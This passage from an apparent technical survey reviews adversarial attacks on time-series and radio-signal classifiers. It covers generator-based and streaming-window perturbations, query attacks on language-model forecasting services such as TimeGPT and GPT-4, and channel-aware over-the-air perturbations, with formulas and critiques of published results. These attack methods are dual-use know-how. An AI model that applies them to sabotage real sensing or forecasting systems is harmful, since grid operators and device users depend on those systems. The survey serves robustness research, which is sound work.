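The fast Fourier transform (FFT) splits a series into its frequencies, which k indexes. For the last fifth of the training, Coda and colleagues switch to a penalty in decibels, which gives more weight to weak frequencies. Suppose the attack raises one frequency from a strength of 100 to 210, and another from 0.01 to 1. The first exceeds its limit of 200 by 10 and the second exceeds its limit of 0.02 by 0.98, so the first penalty is about ten times larger. In decibels, the first excess is only 0.4 dB and the second is 34 dB. The extra weight on weak frequencies matters because a filter can remove the attack most easily at frequencies that are nearly absent from the original data.

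To make the attack insensitive to timing, they shift v by a random amount t at every training step. In Fourier form, this only requires multiplying each coefficient by a phase factor:

$$v_k \rightarrow v_k\, e^{2\pi i k t/T}.$$

T is the length of the perturbation. The factor changes when each wave peaks but not its strength, so the shift leaves the magnitude spectrum unchanged. An attack that works at only one alignment scores badly during training, so the optimiser moves away from it.

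Coda and colleagues tested the method on one-second recordings of spoken commands and on the electrical emissions of 20 household devices, such as a monitor, an alarm clock and a table fan. A network had to identify the command or the device. They counted only inputs that the model originally classified correctly and reported the share whose label changed. Most of their tests used a fairly strong perturbation, 10 dB below the signal, or about a third of its amplitude.

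On speech, an attacker with full access to the model succeeded between about 30% and 37% of the time at every time shift. A version trained without random shifts reached 35% when it lined up with the recording and fell below 15% otherwise. On household emissions, the success rate was between 70% and 73% at all shifts, even against a second model whose architecture and training data the attacker knew but whose weights they didn't.

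The filtering test was fairly demanding because the defender filtered the incoming signal and used a model trained on filtered data. Coda and colleagues adjusted the strength of each attack so that all had similar success rates with the widest filter, then narrowed the filter. On speech, their own attack's success rate stayed at or above 32%, while the rates for the other attacks fell from 40% to below 20%. On emissions, their attack averaged 82%, while FGSM and an ordinary universal perturbation fell from 70% to below 40%.

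Staying within the data's frequencies can weaken the attack. Against a separate speech-to-text system, the full attack changed 50.5% of correct transcriptions, barely more than the 48.3% changed by random noise of the same strength. Without the decibel penalty, it changed 73.6%. Coda and colleagues added the perturbations by computer and didn't test them through a loudspeaker or a power line, so the attack's resistance to real distortion is still a prediction.

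### Generating a perturbation in one pass

A universal perturbation is fast because it ignores the particular input, but this also limits how well it can work. Another approach trains a second neural network, a generator, to produce a different perturbation for each input. Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026), in *GENADA*, did this for classifiers with two classes. Their generator G takes a series x and produces

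$$\delta = \varepsilon \tanh(G(x)).$$

The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, so no reading can change by more than ε. During training, the researchers freeze the target model f and adjust the generator's parameters θ to minimise

$$L\big(f(x + \varepsilon \tanh(G_\theta(x))),\, \neg y\big),$$

where ¬y is the wrong one of the two labels. The loss is low when the target model confidently gives the wrong answer. After training, they replace tanh with the sign function, which moves every reading by exactly +ε or −ε. If the generator's output for two readings is 0.2 and −1.5 and ε is 0.3, the changes are about 0.06 and −0.27 in training but 0.3 and −0.3 in use. They keep the smooth function for training because the sign function has no useful gradient.

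An iterative version applies the generator several times, using a fraction of the budget each time. To save memory, the researchers train only the last three steps at first, then include one more step each epoch (one pass through the data).

They tested both versions on household power consumption, hand movements and food spectra, with ε between 0.3 and 0.4. This is three to four times the value Ismail Fawaz and colleagues used on the same archive. The table gives the fooling rate, the percentage of test series whose predicted label changed. PatchTST is a transformer, and ResCNN is a convolutional network.

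| Dataset | Target | FGSM | Iterative FGSM | GENADA | Iterative GENADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power use | LSTM | 36.1 | 11.3 | 18.5 | 67.4 |
| Power use | PatchTST | 38.2 | 67.4 | 66.1 | 57.2 |
| Power use | ResCNN | 38.2 | 88.7 | 45.6 | 74.4 |
| Hand movement | LSTM | 53.3 | 82.0 | 71.3 | 77.3 |
| Hand movement | PatchTST | 87.6 | 96.9 | 77.3 | 90.7 |
| Hand movement | ResCNN | 6.4 | 98.9 | 87.3 | 77.3 |
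| Food spectra | LSTM | 82.4 | 87.3 | 78.9 | 75.7 |
| Food spectra | PatchTST | 62.9 | 89.3 | 95.1 | 90.0 |
| Food spectra | ResCNN | 22.7 | 96.9 | 97.3 | 53.0 |

GENADA can fairly be called "competitive" with iterative FGSM, but it is usually the weaker attack. Averaged over the nine cases, iterative FGSM changed 80% of labels, GENADA 71% and its iterative version 74%. GENADA beat iterative FGSM in three cases, each time by less than eight percentage points. In the first row, iterative FGSM did worse than a single FGSM step, which suggests that it was not working properly there. The GENADA figures are the best results from several generator architectures, so a generator chosen in advance might do worse.

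GENADA generates perturbations faster than iterative FGSM. For each new series, it needs one forward pass through the generator, while iterative FGSM with ten steps needs ten rounds of gradient computation through the target. Baronov and colleagues report that their two versions were the fastest attacks they tested, but they show the times only as points on a graph, without giving exact values. The generator must also first be trained for up to 200 epochs, so GENADA saves time overall only if the attacker wants many perturbations.

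The basic training method in *GENADA* is a white-box attack, because the loss above passes through f and every update to the generator needs f's gradient. The attacker no longer needs the target's gradients once training is over. The paper's problem statement describes a black-box setting, in which the attacker has no access to the model and can't compute its gradients, but Baronov and colleagues acknowledge later that the method requires white-box access. They also found that generators work when their architecture differs from the target's, and take this as support for black-box use. But if the attacker trained the generator through the target, that required access to the target whatever the generator's architecture.

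They offer a second method, distillation, that comes closer. The attacker runs iterative FGSM once on each training series, stores the perturbations and trains a generator to imitate them. The attacker needs the target to make the stored perturbations, but not to train the generator. On the food data, with 613 training series, the best generators nearly matched the attack they were imitating. On hand movements, with only 50 training series, the weaker generators were much less successful than that attack. Baronov and colleagues suggest that a black-box attack could supply the stored perturbations instead, which would remove the need for gradients, but they used iterative FGSM in their tests.

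*Adversarial Attacks on Time Series* (Karim, Majumdar and Darabi, 2019) describes an older generator attack under a stricter definition of black-box, in which the attacker sees only the labels the target outputs and has no access to its training data. The attack trains a surrogate model on those labels, then trains the generator against the surrogate. This makes it possible to attack nearest-neighbour classifiers that use DTW, which have no gradients. Making a new adversarial example still requires a gradient, but it comes from the surrogate, which is small enough that a portable device could run it.

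With one fixed target class, the black-box attack on a convolutional network found 402 adversarial examples in a dataset of chlorine concentrations, but only 4 in a set of ECGs and 5 in a set of earthquake recordings. The datasets differ in size, so these counts can't be compared as success rates. Across the 42 datasets, attacks that used the network's own gradients found significantly more examples than attacks that used a surrogate.

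### Editing time steps instead of adding noise

All of these methods add a perturbation to the readings. In *Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing*, Tamura, Iwana and Lee instead insert and delete time steps in recordings of online handwriting, which are series of pen positions captured as someone writes on a screen. Adding noise to these positions makes the strokes visibly shaky.

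Each round of the attack deletes one point and inserts another halfway between two neighbouring points, so the series stays the same length. For example, a pen might move along a straight line through positions (0, 2, 4, 8, 12). Deleting the 4 and inserting a 10 between the last two points gives (0, 2, 8, 10, 12). The drawn line is identical, but the pen now seems to speed up earlier and slow down towards the end. Written as an added perturbation, the same edit is (0, 0, 4, 2, 0), which would count as a large change under an ordinary perturbation budget.

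The attack chooses its edits by salience, an estimate of how much each moment supports the correct label. The researchers compute it with Grad-CAM, a method for explaining a network's decisions. Inside the network, each feature channel k has an activation A at every moment τ. Grad-CAM measures how strongly the class score z responds to each channel on average, then uses these responses as weights:

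$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{T'}\sum_{\tau} \frac{\partial z}{\partial A^k_\tau}, \qquad s_\tau = \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_\tau.$$

T′ is the number of moments in that layer. The researchers stretch the resulting scores s to the length of the input. In each round, they delete the point with the highest score and insert one where the average score of two neighbours is lowest. They never delete the first or last point, or a point they have just inserted. They repeat this until the label changes or the attack reaches its limit. Some characters changed label after a single round, so their classification had depended on as little as one recorded moment.

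Tamura and colleagues made all their adversarial examples using one convolutional network, then tested them on three other networks without feedback or a second attempt. On handwritten digits, their edits lowered the first network's accuracy from 98.9% to 25.5%. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest added perturbation that causes an error, lowered it to 0.69%. On the other networks, however, their edits lowered accuracy more than the Carlini–Wagner attack did. A transformer, for example, was 97.1% accurate on the Carlini–Wagner examples and 68.8% accurate on the edited ones.

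The gap was wider on a dataset with 3,755 Chinese characters. The edits reduced the transformer's accuracy from 96.3% to 47.9%, while none of the seven added-noise attacks brought it below 90%. Across four datasets and three unseen networks, an added-noise attack did better than editing in only one of the twelve comparisons, by 1.6 percentage points.

This comparison favours editing somewhat, because the researchers capped most of the noise attacks at a fixed ε but limited editing only by the number of rounds. To check the visible effect, they drew the characters and compared the images using SSIM, a structural similarity measure that equals 1 for identical images. For digits, editing scored 0.746 and Carlini–Wagner 0.760, while the other attacks scored between 0.52 and 0.58. Editing therefore preserves the drawing better than most noise attacks, though enough edits still cut corners off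 curved strokes. The researchers have not yet asked people whether the results look natural or still show the same character.

The attack also depends on whether the points are respaced before or after the edit. The researchers edited the shorter handwriting series after these had been converted to 50 points each. If a recogniser instead spaced the points evenly along the drawn line after receiving them, it would undo much of the change, because the line itself stays nearly the same. A system that reads an accelerometer can't do this, because it has no drawn line and the timing of the readings is part of the movement it has to recognise.

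## How are models attacked that read a continuous stream?

In many IoT systems, the model reads a continuous stream through a sliding window. Each new reading replaces the oldest one in the window, and the model then computes a new answer. Because consecutive windows share most of their readings, an attack that treats each window as a separate recording can require several different changes to the same reading.

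Suppose five readings have arrived and the model uses windows of three. Window 1 holds readings 1 to 3, window 2 holds readings 2 to 4, and window 3 holds readings 3 to 5, so the third reading lies in all three. Let the model be a toy forecaster that predicts the next reading from a window (a, b, c) as

$$0.5a - b + 1.5c.$$

To make the forecasts too high, an attacker who can change each reading by ε should raise a and c and lower b. But the third reading is c in window 1, b in window 2 and a in window 3.

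| | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for window 1 | +ε | −ε | **+ε** | | |
| Best for window 2 | | +ε | **−ε** | +ε | |
| Best for window 3 | | | **+ε** | −ε | +ε |
| Best single version | +ε | −ε | **+ε** | +ε | +ε |

Attacking each window separately raises each forecast by 3ε, or 9ε in total. An attacker couldn't do this by interfering with the sensor, because it reports the third reading only once. Malware that edits each window just before the model receives it could do it, but it would have to keep rewriting readings the system had already recorded.

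The last row of the table shows the best attack that changes each reading only once. To find it, the attacker adds up each reading's weights across all its windows. For the third reading, the sum is 1.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 1, which is positive, so the attacker raises it. The forecasts then rise by 3ε, 0 and ε, a total of 4ε. In this example, being limited to one change per reading reduces the attack's effect by more than half.

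### One perturbation for each reading

Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, turn this requirement into a constraint. If position l of window n holds the reading v from time t, then

$$\delta_{n,l} = p_t \quad \text{and} \quad |p_t| \le \varepsilon\,|v_t|.$$

Every window that contains the reading gets the same change p. The size of p is limited to a fraction ε of the reading, so with ε = 0.1 a reading of 50 can change by up to 5 and a reading of 0 can't change.

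To choose p, they add up the gradients from all the windows that contain the reading:

$$g_t = \sum_{n:\, v_t \in x_n} \frac{\partial L(f(x_n + \delta_n),\, y_n)}{\partial v_t}.$$

This is the same sum as in the toy example, with gradients in place of fixed weights. Here f is a forecaster, y is what actually happened after window n, and L is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. For positive readings, each step of the attack then updates a running direction ω and moves p along it:

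$$\omega_t \leftarrow \mu\,\omega_t + \frac{g_t}{\|g_t\|_1}, \qquad p_t \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(p_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\omega_t)\,v_t,\; \varepsilon v_t\big).$$

The factor μ sets how much of the earlier direction carries over, α is a small step size, and clip keeps p within the budget. Each step needs one gradient computation per window, as in PGD, because the attacker can store the gradients and add them up.

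Su and colleagues attacked four forecasting networks that use 96 readings to predict the next 96. The table shows the average rise in mean squared error when the attacker has a 10% budget and full access to the models. Momentum FGSM is an iterative form of FGSM that also keeps a running direction, but computes it separately for each window.

| Data | PGD | Momentum FGSM | Unified attack |
|---|---|---|---|
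| Electrical transformer | 4.6% | 6.4% | 10.9% |
| Electricity use | 5.4% | 8.4% | 25.7% |
| Road traffic | 1.9% | 3.1% | 9.5% |

One network accounts for much of the 25.7%. Its error rose by 55.6%, while the other three networks' errors rose by 15% to 24%.

The comparison also puts the older attacks at a disadvantage. They produce a different perturbation for each window, so Su and colleagues made them consistent by randomly choosing one window's value for each reading. In the toy example, this random choice raises the forecasts by a total of about 2.3ε on average, compared with 4ε for the best consistent attack. A more demanding test would also use the summed gradients in PGD. On one network, the unified attack was close to full strength after a single step, which suggests that most of its advantage comes from summing the gradients.

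Su and colleagues also let the older attacks change each window freely. On the traffic data, PGD then raised one network's error by 59.6%, and the strongest attack raised it by 105%. The unified attack raised the same network's error by 15.5%. Results from attacks on separate windows may therefore greatly overstate what someone could do by altering the data stream.

The unified attack transfers weakly to other networks. When Su and colleagues made the perturbations on one network and tested them on the other three, mean squared error rose by an average of 6.5%, 8.0% and 2.1% on the three datasets. The best older attack on each dataset raised the error by 4.3%, 4.4% and 0.6%.

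A larger practical limitation is that the attack uses future readings. The last window to contain a reading ends 95 readings later, and the loss for that window compares the forecast with the 96 outcomes after that. To compute one p as the formula requires, the attacker needs up to 191 later readings, or almost eight days of hourly data. Those readings are available when someone tests a model on stored data or tampers with an archive. An attacker who alters readings as they arrive would have to guess the later ones, and Su and colleagues don't test how much that would weaken the attack.

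### Choosing when to act

*INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who attacks while the data is streaming and knows the model's internals, but has only a fixed-size buffer of recent data. The target is a convolutional network that predicts a household's electricity use one minute ahead.

The attacker disturbs only some of the forecasts, and chooses them using prediction intervals. A prediction interval is a range that should contain the true value with a chosen probability. It might run from 1.8 to 2.2 kilowatts on a quiet night, and from 0.5 to 3.5 kilowatts at dinner time, when someone could switch on an oven. Let W be the width of the current interval. The attacker acts when

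$$W_t \ge T_t,$$

where T is a high quantile of the recent widths. For an attack rate of 10%, T is the 90th percentile, so the attacker acts when the interval is among the widest tenth of recent ones. The threshold rises and falls with the household's habits, which a fixed threshold would not. Once the condition holds, the attacker applies FGSM or one of two iterative versions of it.

A wide interval normally indicates low confidence, but Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues describe it as a sign of high confidence. They also explain that intervals widen when demand is volatile. The attack therefore concentrates on moments when the forecast is least certain, many of which are peaks in demand. Errors at those moments could matter most to a grid operator.

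They compared this with an attack that acted about equally often but ignored the intervals. With the smallest budget, the error under the selective attack was up to 2.42 times as large on data from 25 houses in Texas, where it acted at fewer than 10% of time steps, and up to 2.17 times as large on a second dataset. With the largest budget, the ratio was between 1.08 and 1.63.

The 2.42 compares the forecast errors under two attacks, not the errors with and without an attack. Each error covers only the time steps that the attack disturbed. The selective attack picks volatile moments, when the forecast would probably have been worse anyway. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues don't report the error without an attack at those moments, so their results don't show how much of the difference the perturbations caused.

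They also tested a detector of adversarial inputs. With FGSM at the smallest budget on the second dataset, its F1 score was 0.369 against the unselective attack and 0.165 against the selective one. They explain that the detector still caught a large share of the attacks but also flagged many clean inputs. An operator would therefore have trouble telling which alarms to believe.

INTARG solves the timing problem better than the overlap problem. Its formulation does not require a reading altered in one window to keep its altered value in the next. An attacker who interferes with live Wi-Fi sensing must handle both problems at once.

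### A run of errors at CERN

A single wrong answer may do little harm if the next window corrects it. Fink and colleagues looked for lasting errors in a classifier that operators use at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. The collider uses bent crystals to steer stray particles into an absorber before they damage equipment. A crystal works only within a narrow range of angles, so an operator rotates it while one monitor measures radiation near the crystal and another measures it at the absorber. At the right angle, radiation usually falls at the crystal and peaks sharply at the absorber, an effect called channeling.

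A convolutional network reads a sliding window of the two signals and assigns one of three classes: channeling, no channeling, or a "partial well", a weaker effect that occurs at the wrong angle. The operator may stop at a poor angle if the network reports channeling too early, and has to repeat the scan, losing scarce machine time, if the network misses it.

Fink and colleagues are concerned with noise rather than an intruder. They ask whether any plausible disturbance could change the answer, and use adversarial attacks to search for the worst one. Changes in the beam affect both monitors together, while electronic noise affects each separately. They therefore write the perturbation at time t on channel c as

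$$\delta_{t,c} = \sigma_c\big(\varepsilon^{\text{com}} u_t + \varepsilon^{\text{ind}} w_{t,c}\big), \qquad |u_t| \le 1,\; |w_{t,c}| \le 1.$$

Here σ is the channel's standard deviation, u is the shared part and w is the separate part. In the main test, the shared part could reach 10% of the standard deviation and the separate part 2%. These limits come from noise in normal recordings. An ordinary limit of 12% on each channel would also let the two signals move strongly in opposite directions, which this model rules out.

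The network's preprocessing z-normalises each window and then adds zeros at the front to bring it to 630 time steps. Fink and colleagues proved that, because of the normalisation, an attack on the finished input can produce values that no real signal could. The attack can also alter the added zeros, which correspond to no measurement. When the researchers allowed this, the attack appeared to fail on 71.6% of windows, but when they checked the results against the real system, it failed on 91.9%.

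They avoided both errors by placing the preprocessing and the noise formula in front of the network as an extra layer. Standard attack software could then adjust u and w directly, and every result was a possible signal. With this set-up, PGD failed on 79.4% of test windows in one software package and 83.8% in another. The gap shows that such figures depend on how well the attack searches. Both percentages are upper limits on robustness, because a better attack might succeed where this one failed.

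To study lasting errors, Fink and colleagues defined an **adversarial sequence** as a run of misclassified windows in which every shared reading keeps the same altered value across windows, the consistency rule that Su and colleagues use. Fink's team then optimised one perturbation to make the network misclassify as many of windows 190 to 205 of a recorded scan as possible. The network's classification changed from channeling to partial well across the targeted region, and the class probabilities changed smoothly from window to window. Operators look for trends, so they would probably find a smooth run of errors more convincing than an isolated jump. The team demonstrated this on only one recording, chosen because it contained all three classes, so it shows that such runs can happen but not how often.

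It is also hard to prove that a run of errors must end. Once the earlier readings are fixed, the attacker can change only the newest one, so proving this means showing that no allowed value of that reading keeps the error going. This is the same kind of problem as proving that a network has no adversarial example near a given input, which is computationally hard in general.

Fink and colleagues then fine-tuned the network on adversarial examples that PGD generated during training. The table gives the network's accuracy on clean windows and its robust accuracy, the share of windows on which the attack failed. The column headings give the limit on the shared part of the noise.

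| Network | Clean | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.9% | 87.2% | 79.4% | 39.2% |
| Fine-tuned | 94.3% | 91.9% | 86.2% | 57.8% |

The largest gain, 18.6 percentage points, came at the largest budget, where the attack still succeeded on 42% of windows. Clean accuracy rose by 0.4 points, but this is one more correct window out of 296, too small a change to count as an improvement. Fink and colleagues conclude that fully automatic alignment remains difficult.

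### Steering a forecast towards a target

A forecast has no single wrong class for an attacker to aim at. A targeted attack on a forecaster instead specifies a whole future series and tries to bring the forecast close to it. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fre-CW*, adapt the Carlini–Wagner attack for this purpose. Their attack minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{freq}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{time}}.$$

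With r for the perturbation, y′ for the target series and F for the normalised Fourier transform, the two parts are

$$L_{\text{time}} = \|r\|_2 + \mathrm{MSE}\big(f(x+r),\, y'\big),$$

$$L_{\text{freq}} = |F(x+r) - F(x)| + |F(f(x+r)) - F(y')|.$$

Each loss keeps the altered input close to the original and pulls the forecast towards the target. Forecasting models tend to learn slow trends well and rapid changes poorly, so the frequency loss compares frequencies directly, which gives the rapid ones more influence on the attack. Its first term, which keeps the input close to the original, also discourages obvious rapid noise in the input.

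On data from an electrical transformer, PatchTST's forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.386 from the attacker's target before any attack. PGD reduced this to 0.297, the adapted Carlini–Wagner attack to 0.285 and Fre-CW to 0.271. Fre-CW came closest to the target on all six datasets and both models tested, though often by a small margin.

The choice of target makes these numbers hard to interpret. Feng and colleagues set the target to the true future values plus 10% of their size, so the attacker has to know the future to build it. A perfect forecast would come very close to this target, because the two would differ by only 10% of each true value. PatchTST's original forecast was almost as far from the truth (0.382) as from the target (0.386), so an attack that brings it much closer to the target has probably made it more accurate. The experiment shows that small changes to the input can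 steer the forecast, but a harmful attack would need a target further from the truth.

Untargeted attacks avoid this difficulty, but their results were mixed. On the same data, PGD raised the error from 0.382 to 0.574, while Fre-CW raised it to 0.513. On a second transformer dataset, Fre-CW did better, raising the error to 0.523, compared with 0.461 for PGD.

### Forecasters that the attacker can only query

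Some companies offer forecasting as an online service, in which the customer sends a series and receives a forecast but has no access to the model. Several of these forecasters are large language models or have a similar design. LLMTime writes the readings as text and has a model such as GPT-4 continue the sequence of digits. TimeGPT is a commercial model trained from scratch on time series.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting*, attack such services without gradients or knowledge of the future. The attacker first draws a series of random noise with the same mean and spread as the input, and uses it as the target. A forecast that resembles noise has lost the patterns that made it useful. The attacker then adds a small random signal θ to the input and checks whether the forecast has moved closer to the target.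 If D is the distance between forecast and target, the estimated gradient is

$$g = \frac{D(x+\theta) - D(x)}{\theta},$$

where the division applies to each reading separately. Suppose θ = (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) and the distance falls from 5.0 to 4.8. The attacker should then move the three readings up, down and up by the full budget. If the distance had risen, the attacker should move them the opposite way. The top of the fraction is one number for the whole series, so each comparison reveals only whether the random pattern as a whole helps. A true gradient would give a separate direction for each reading.

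Liu and colleagues set the budget to 2% of each dataset's mean and compared the attack with random noise of the same strength. The table gives mean squared errors for some of their tests. iTransformer is a smaller forecasting network that they trained on each dataset.

| Model and data | Clean | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, road traffic | 0.805 | 0.883 | 1.417 |
| GPT-3.5, road traffic | 0.837 | 0.882 | 0.955 |
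| iTransformer, road traffic | 1.081 | 1.103 | 1.097 |
| TimeGPT, exchange rates | 0.256 | 0.329 | 0.578 |
| iTransformer, exchange rates | 0.034 | 0.044 | 0.049 |
| TimeGPT, electrical transformer | 0.059 | 0.059 | 0.060 |

The attack more than doubled TimeGPT's error on exchange rates and had almost no effect on its forecasts for the electrical transformer. This variation makes it hard to give one figure for how vulnerable these models are. Liu and colleagues conclude that forecasters based on language models are generally less robust than smaller networks. The traffic results for GPT-4 support this, but iTransformer, one of the smaller networks, had a 44% rise in error on exchange rates. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now several generations old, so their results may not hold for current language models.

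Ma, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check*, repeated the attack on energy data while developing a detector for it. They used a perturbation scale of 0.2, apparently a much larger budget. On Romania's electricity consumption, TimeGPT's mean absolute error, the average size of its misses, rose from 0.154 to 0.423. They also attacked TimesFM, Google's open-weights forecaster. On consumption data from Illinois, the query attack raised its error from 0.257 to 0.425, and PGD raised it to 0.665. A query attack that altered only 40% of the readings raised it to 0.403. They made sure the attacks succeeded before testing the detector, so these figures may not represent an average attempt. *Detect, Repair and Audit* (2026), a paper on energy forecasting, still cites Liu and colleagues' method as the attack aimed at this type of model.

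*Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares six forecasters pretrained on large collections of time series. The attacker again doesn't know the true future, and uses the model's original forecast instead. An untargeted attack pushes the new forecast away from the original. A targeted attack pushes it towards a version of the original that has been rescaled, flipped or given a steady drift. For example, adding a drift of 1 per step to a forecast of (10, 12, 14) gives the target (11, 14, 17). Changing the overall shape or trend was easier than changing one part of the forecast.

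PGD raised TimesFM's error to as much as 50 times its clean value, averaged over a range of budgets. SimBA, a query attack that tries one change at a time and keeps those that help, raised it to between 2 and 5 times the clean value. But on TimeMoE, SimBA did more damage than PGD on all eight datasets. PGD has more information and should do at least as well, so its weaker result suggests that TimeMoE's gradients were misleading and is only weak evidence that the model is robust.

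Zhang and colleagues cap each change at 0.25 to 1 times the variance of the input series. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the number of standard deviations this budget allows depends on the units. A series with a standard deviation of 10 has a variance of 100, and the largest budget would allow changes of ten standard deviations. Unless the series were normalised first, some of these perturbations may have been very large.

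Pretrained forecasters also did badly in a test without an attacker. *TS-Fault* (2026) simulated faults that disrupt a series' usual structure. TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai were among the more accurate of 21 models on clean data, but had the three largest relative increases in error under faults. This may be because they rely heavily on the regular patterns they learned in pretraining.

Zhang and colleagues found that the readings just before the forecast have the most influence on it. This may be their most useful finding for a live attacker, who can still change those readings. The effect of window length is less clear. In their tests, lengthening the input from 128 to 512 readings increased the error under PGD more than sevenfold when the attacker could change half of the readings. Su and colleagues, however, found lower errors under attack as they lengthened the input from 48 to 120 readings.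 The two studies used different models and budgets. A longer input can also improve the clean forecast, which would lower the error under attack even if the perturbation added just as much error.

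## How are radio signal classifiers attacked over the air?

One of the two main jobs neural networks do on raw radio signals is **modulation classification**, which means working out how a transmitter encodes bits in the wave. BPSK sends one bit at a time using two phases, QPSK sends two bits using four phases, and QAM16 sends four bits using sixteen combinations of amplitude and phase. Regulators use these classifiers to monitor a frequency band, and eavesdroppers use them as a step towards decoding a message.

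In **radio fingerprinting**, a neural network identifies an individual device by small imperfections in its transmitter. This could suit cheap IoT devices. *White-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) points out that distributing cryptographic keys may take too many resources for such devices, and that anyone can forge a software address.

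Research on attacking these networks started with modulation classification. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, Sadeghi and Larsson (2018) attacked a small convolutional network that sorts signals into 11 modulations. They used RML2016.10a, a public dataset of 220,000 simulated signals with 128 IQ samples each. For each wrong class, their attack computes the gradient direction towards that class, then uses binary search to find the smallest perturbation in that direction that changes the label. It keeps the perturbation that needs the least power.

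A radio signal always arrives with noise, so they compared the perturbation with the noise as well as with the signal. In decibels, the perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) is

$$\mathrm{PNR} = \mathrm{PSR} + \mathrm{SNR},$$

where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio. If the signal is 10 dB above the noise and the perturbation is 10 dB below the signal, the PNR is 0 dB, so the perturbation is exactly as strong as the noise. Sadeghi and Larsson call a perturbation at or below this level nearly imperceptible. At about 0 dB, their attack could make the network misclassify every signal, at all three signal-to-noise ratios they tested.

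That attack needs the exact input, so they also made a universal perturbation. They collected the gradient directions for a sample of inputs and used principal component analysis to find the direction that accounts for most of their variation. This took 0.3 seconds, compared with 20 to 30 seconds for Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' algorithm. At a PSR of −10 dB, the perturbation cut the network's accuracy by half. It worked nearly as well when they made it on a surrogate model with a different architecture and shifted it randomly in time, so an attacker would not have to line it up with the signal.

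These attacks all ran in software, so the perturbation reached the classifier exactly as the attacker had designed it. In a real attack, it would have to travel by radio.

### How the channel changes a perturbation

Suppose a transmitter sends the IQ samples x while an attacker elsewhere sends the perturbation δ. The receiver gets the sum of the two, but each has passed through its own channel. For sample j,

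$$r_j = h^{\text{tx}}_j\, x_j + h^{\text{adv}}_j\, \delta_j + n_j,$$

where n is noise and the two h terms are the gains of the transmitter's and the attacker's channels. A gain is a complex number. Its size strengthens or weakens the signal, and its angle rotates the signal's phase. Sadeghi and Larsson's test corresponds to a gain of 1 for the attacker in every sample.

For example, a toy classifier computes the score 2I − Q from one IQ sample and is correct when the score is positive. Without an attack, the received sample is (0.4, 0.5), so the score is 0.3. The attacker transmits the perturbation (−0.2, 0.2).

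| Attacker's channel gain | Perturbation on arrival | Received sample | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | (−0.2, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.7) | −0.3 |
| 0.4 (weakened) | (−0.08, 0.08) | (0.32, 0.58) | 0.06 |
| j (quarter turn) | (−0.2, −0.2) | (0.2, 0.3) | 0.1 |
| −1 (half turn) | (0.2, −0.2) | (0.6, 0.3) | 0.9 |

The attack succeeds only in the first row. With a gain of −1, the perturbation arrives at full strength but with its sign reversed, so it helps the classifier by tripling the score of the correct answer.

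If the signal travels along a single direct path, moving the attacker's antenna half a wavelength further from the receiver shifts the signal's phase by half a turn, which reverses the perturbation. That distance is about 17 cm at 868 MHz, a frequency that LoRa devices use in Europe, and about 6 cm at Wi-Fi's 2.4 GHz.

### Attacks that account for the channel

In *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020) tested Sadeghi and Larsson's attack over a simulated channel with fading (random changes in signal strength) and signal loss from distance and obstacles. They used the same dataset and network as Sadeghi and Larsson. When the perturbation was weak compared with the noise, the attack barely reduced the classifier's accuracy.

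They then designed attacks for a known channel. The obvious method is to divide each sample of the desired perturbation by the channel gain, so that the channel restores the intended shape. This wastes power on the samples that the channel weakens most. A better method multiplies the desired perturbation g by the complex conjugate of the gain, which has the same size but the opposite angle:

$$\delta_j = c\,\overline{h^{\text{adv}}_j}\, g_j, \qquad \text{so the receiver gets} \qquad c\,|h^{\text{adv}}_j|^2\, g_j.$$

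The constant c keeps the total power within the budget. The two rotations cancel, and most of the power goes where the channel is strong.

For example, suppose an attacker wants to push two samples equally, with channel gains of 1 and 0.1 and a total energy budget of 1. Dividing each push by its gain means sending about 0.1 and 1.0, so the receiver gets 0.1 in each sample, or 0.2 in total. Multiplying by the gain means sending about 1.0 and 0.1, so the receiver gets 1.0 and 0.01. Against a linear classifier that weighs both samples equally, multiplication has five times the effect of division.

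The untargeted version of the multiplication attack was the strongest at most of the simulated power levels. Kim and colleagues attribute this to its freedom to push the signal in any direction, whereas a targeted attack has only ten wrong modulations to aim at.

This attacker knows the network's internals, the channel to the receiver and the exact signal the receiver gets, including its noise. The perturbation must also arrive synchronized with the signal. No real transmitter could know the noise in advance, so these results are best read as a worst case.

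Kim and colleagues relaxed the assumptions about what the attacker knows one at a time. If the attacker knows only how the channel tends to vary, they can draw many random channels, compute a perturbation for each and use PCA to find the perturbations' common direction. If the input is unknown, the attacker can compute perturbations for signals collected earlier and combine them, either with PCA again or with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns a compact description of its training data and here compresses and averages the perturbations. If the classifier is unknown, the attacker can train a surrogate network to stand in for it.

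Knowing the channel helped the attacker more than knowing the input. A universal perturbation based on 40 collected signals and the exact channel did better than an attack based on the exact input and only the channel's general behaviour. At high power, it also beat the targeted division attack, which used both the channel and the input. However, the channel can be difficult for an attacker to estimate. An attacker can use the receiver's own transmissions if it transmits on the same frequency, but a receiver that only listens provides no signal for this estimate.

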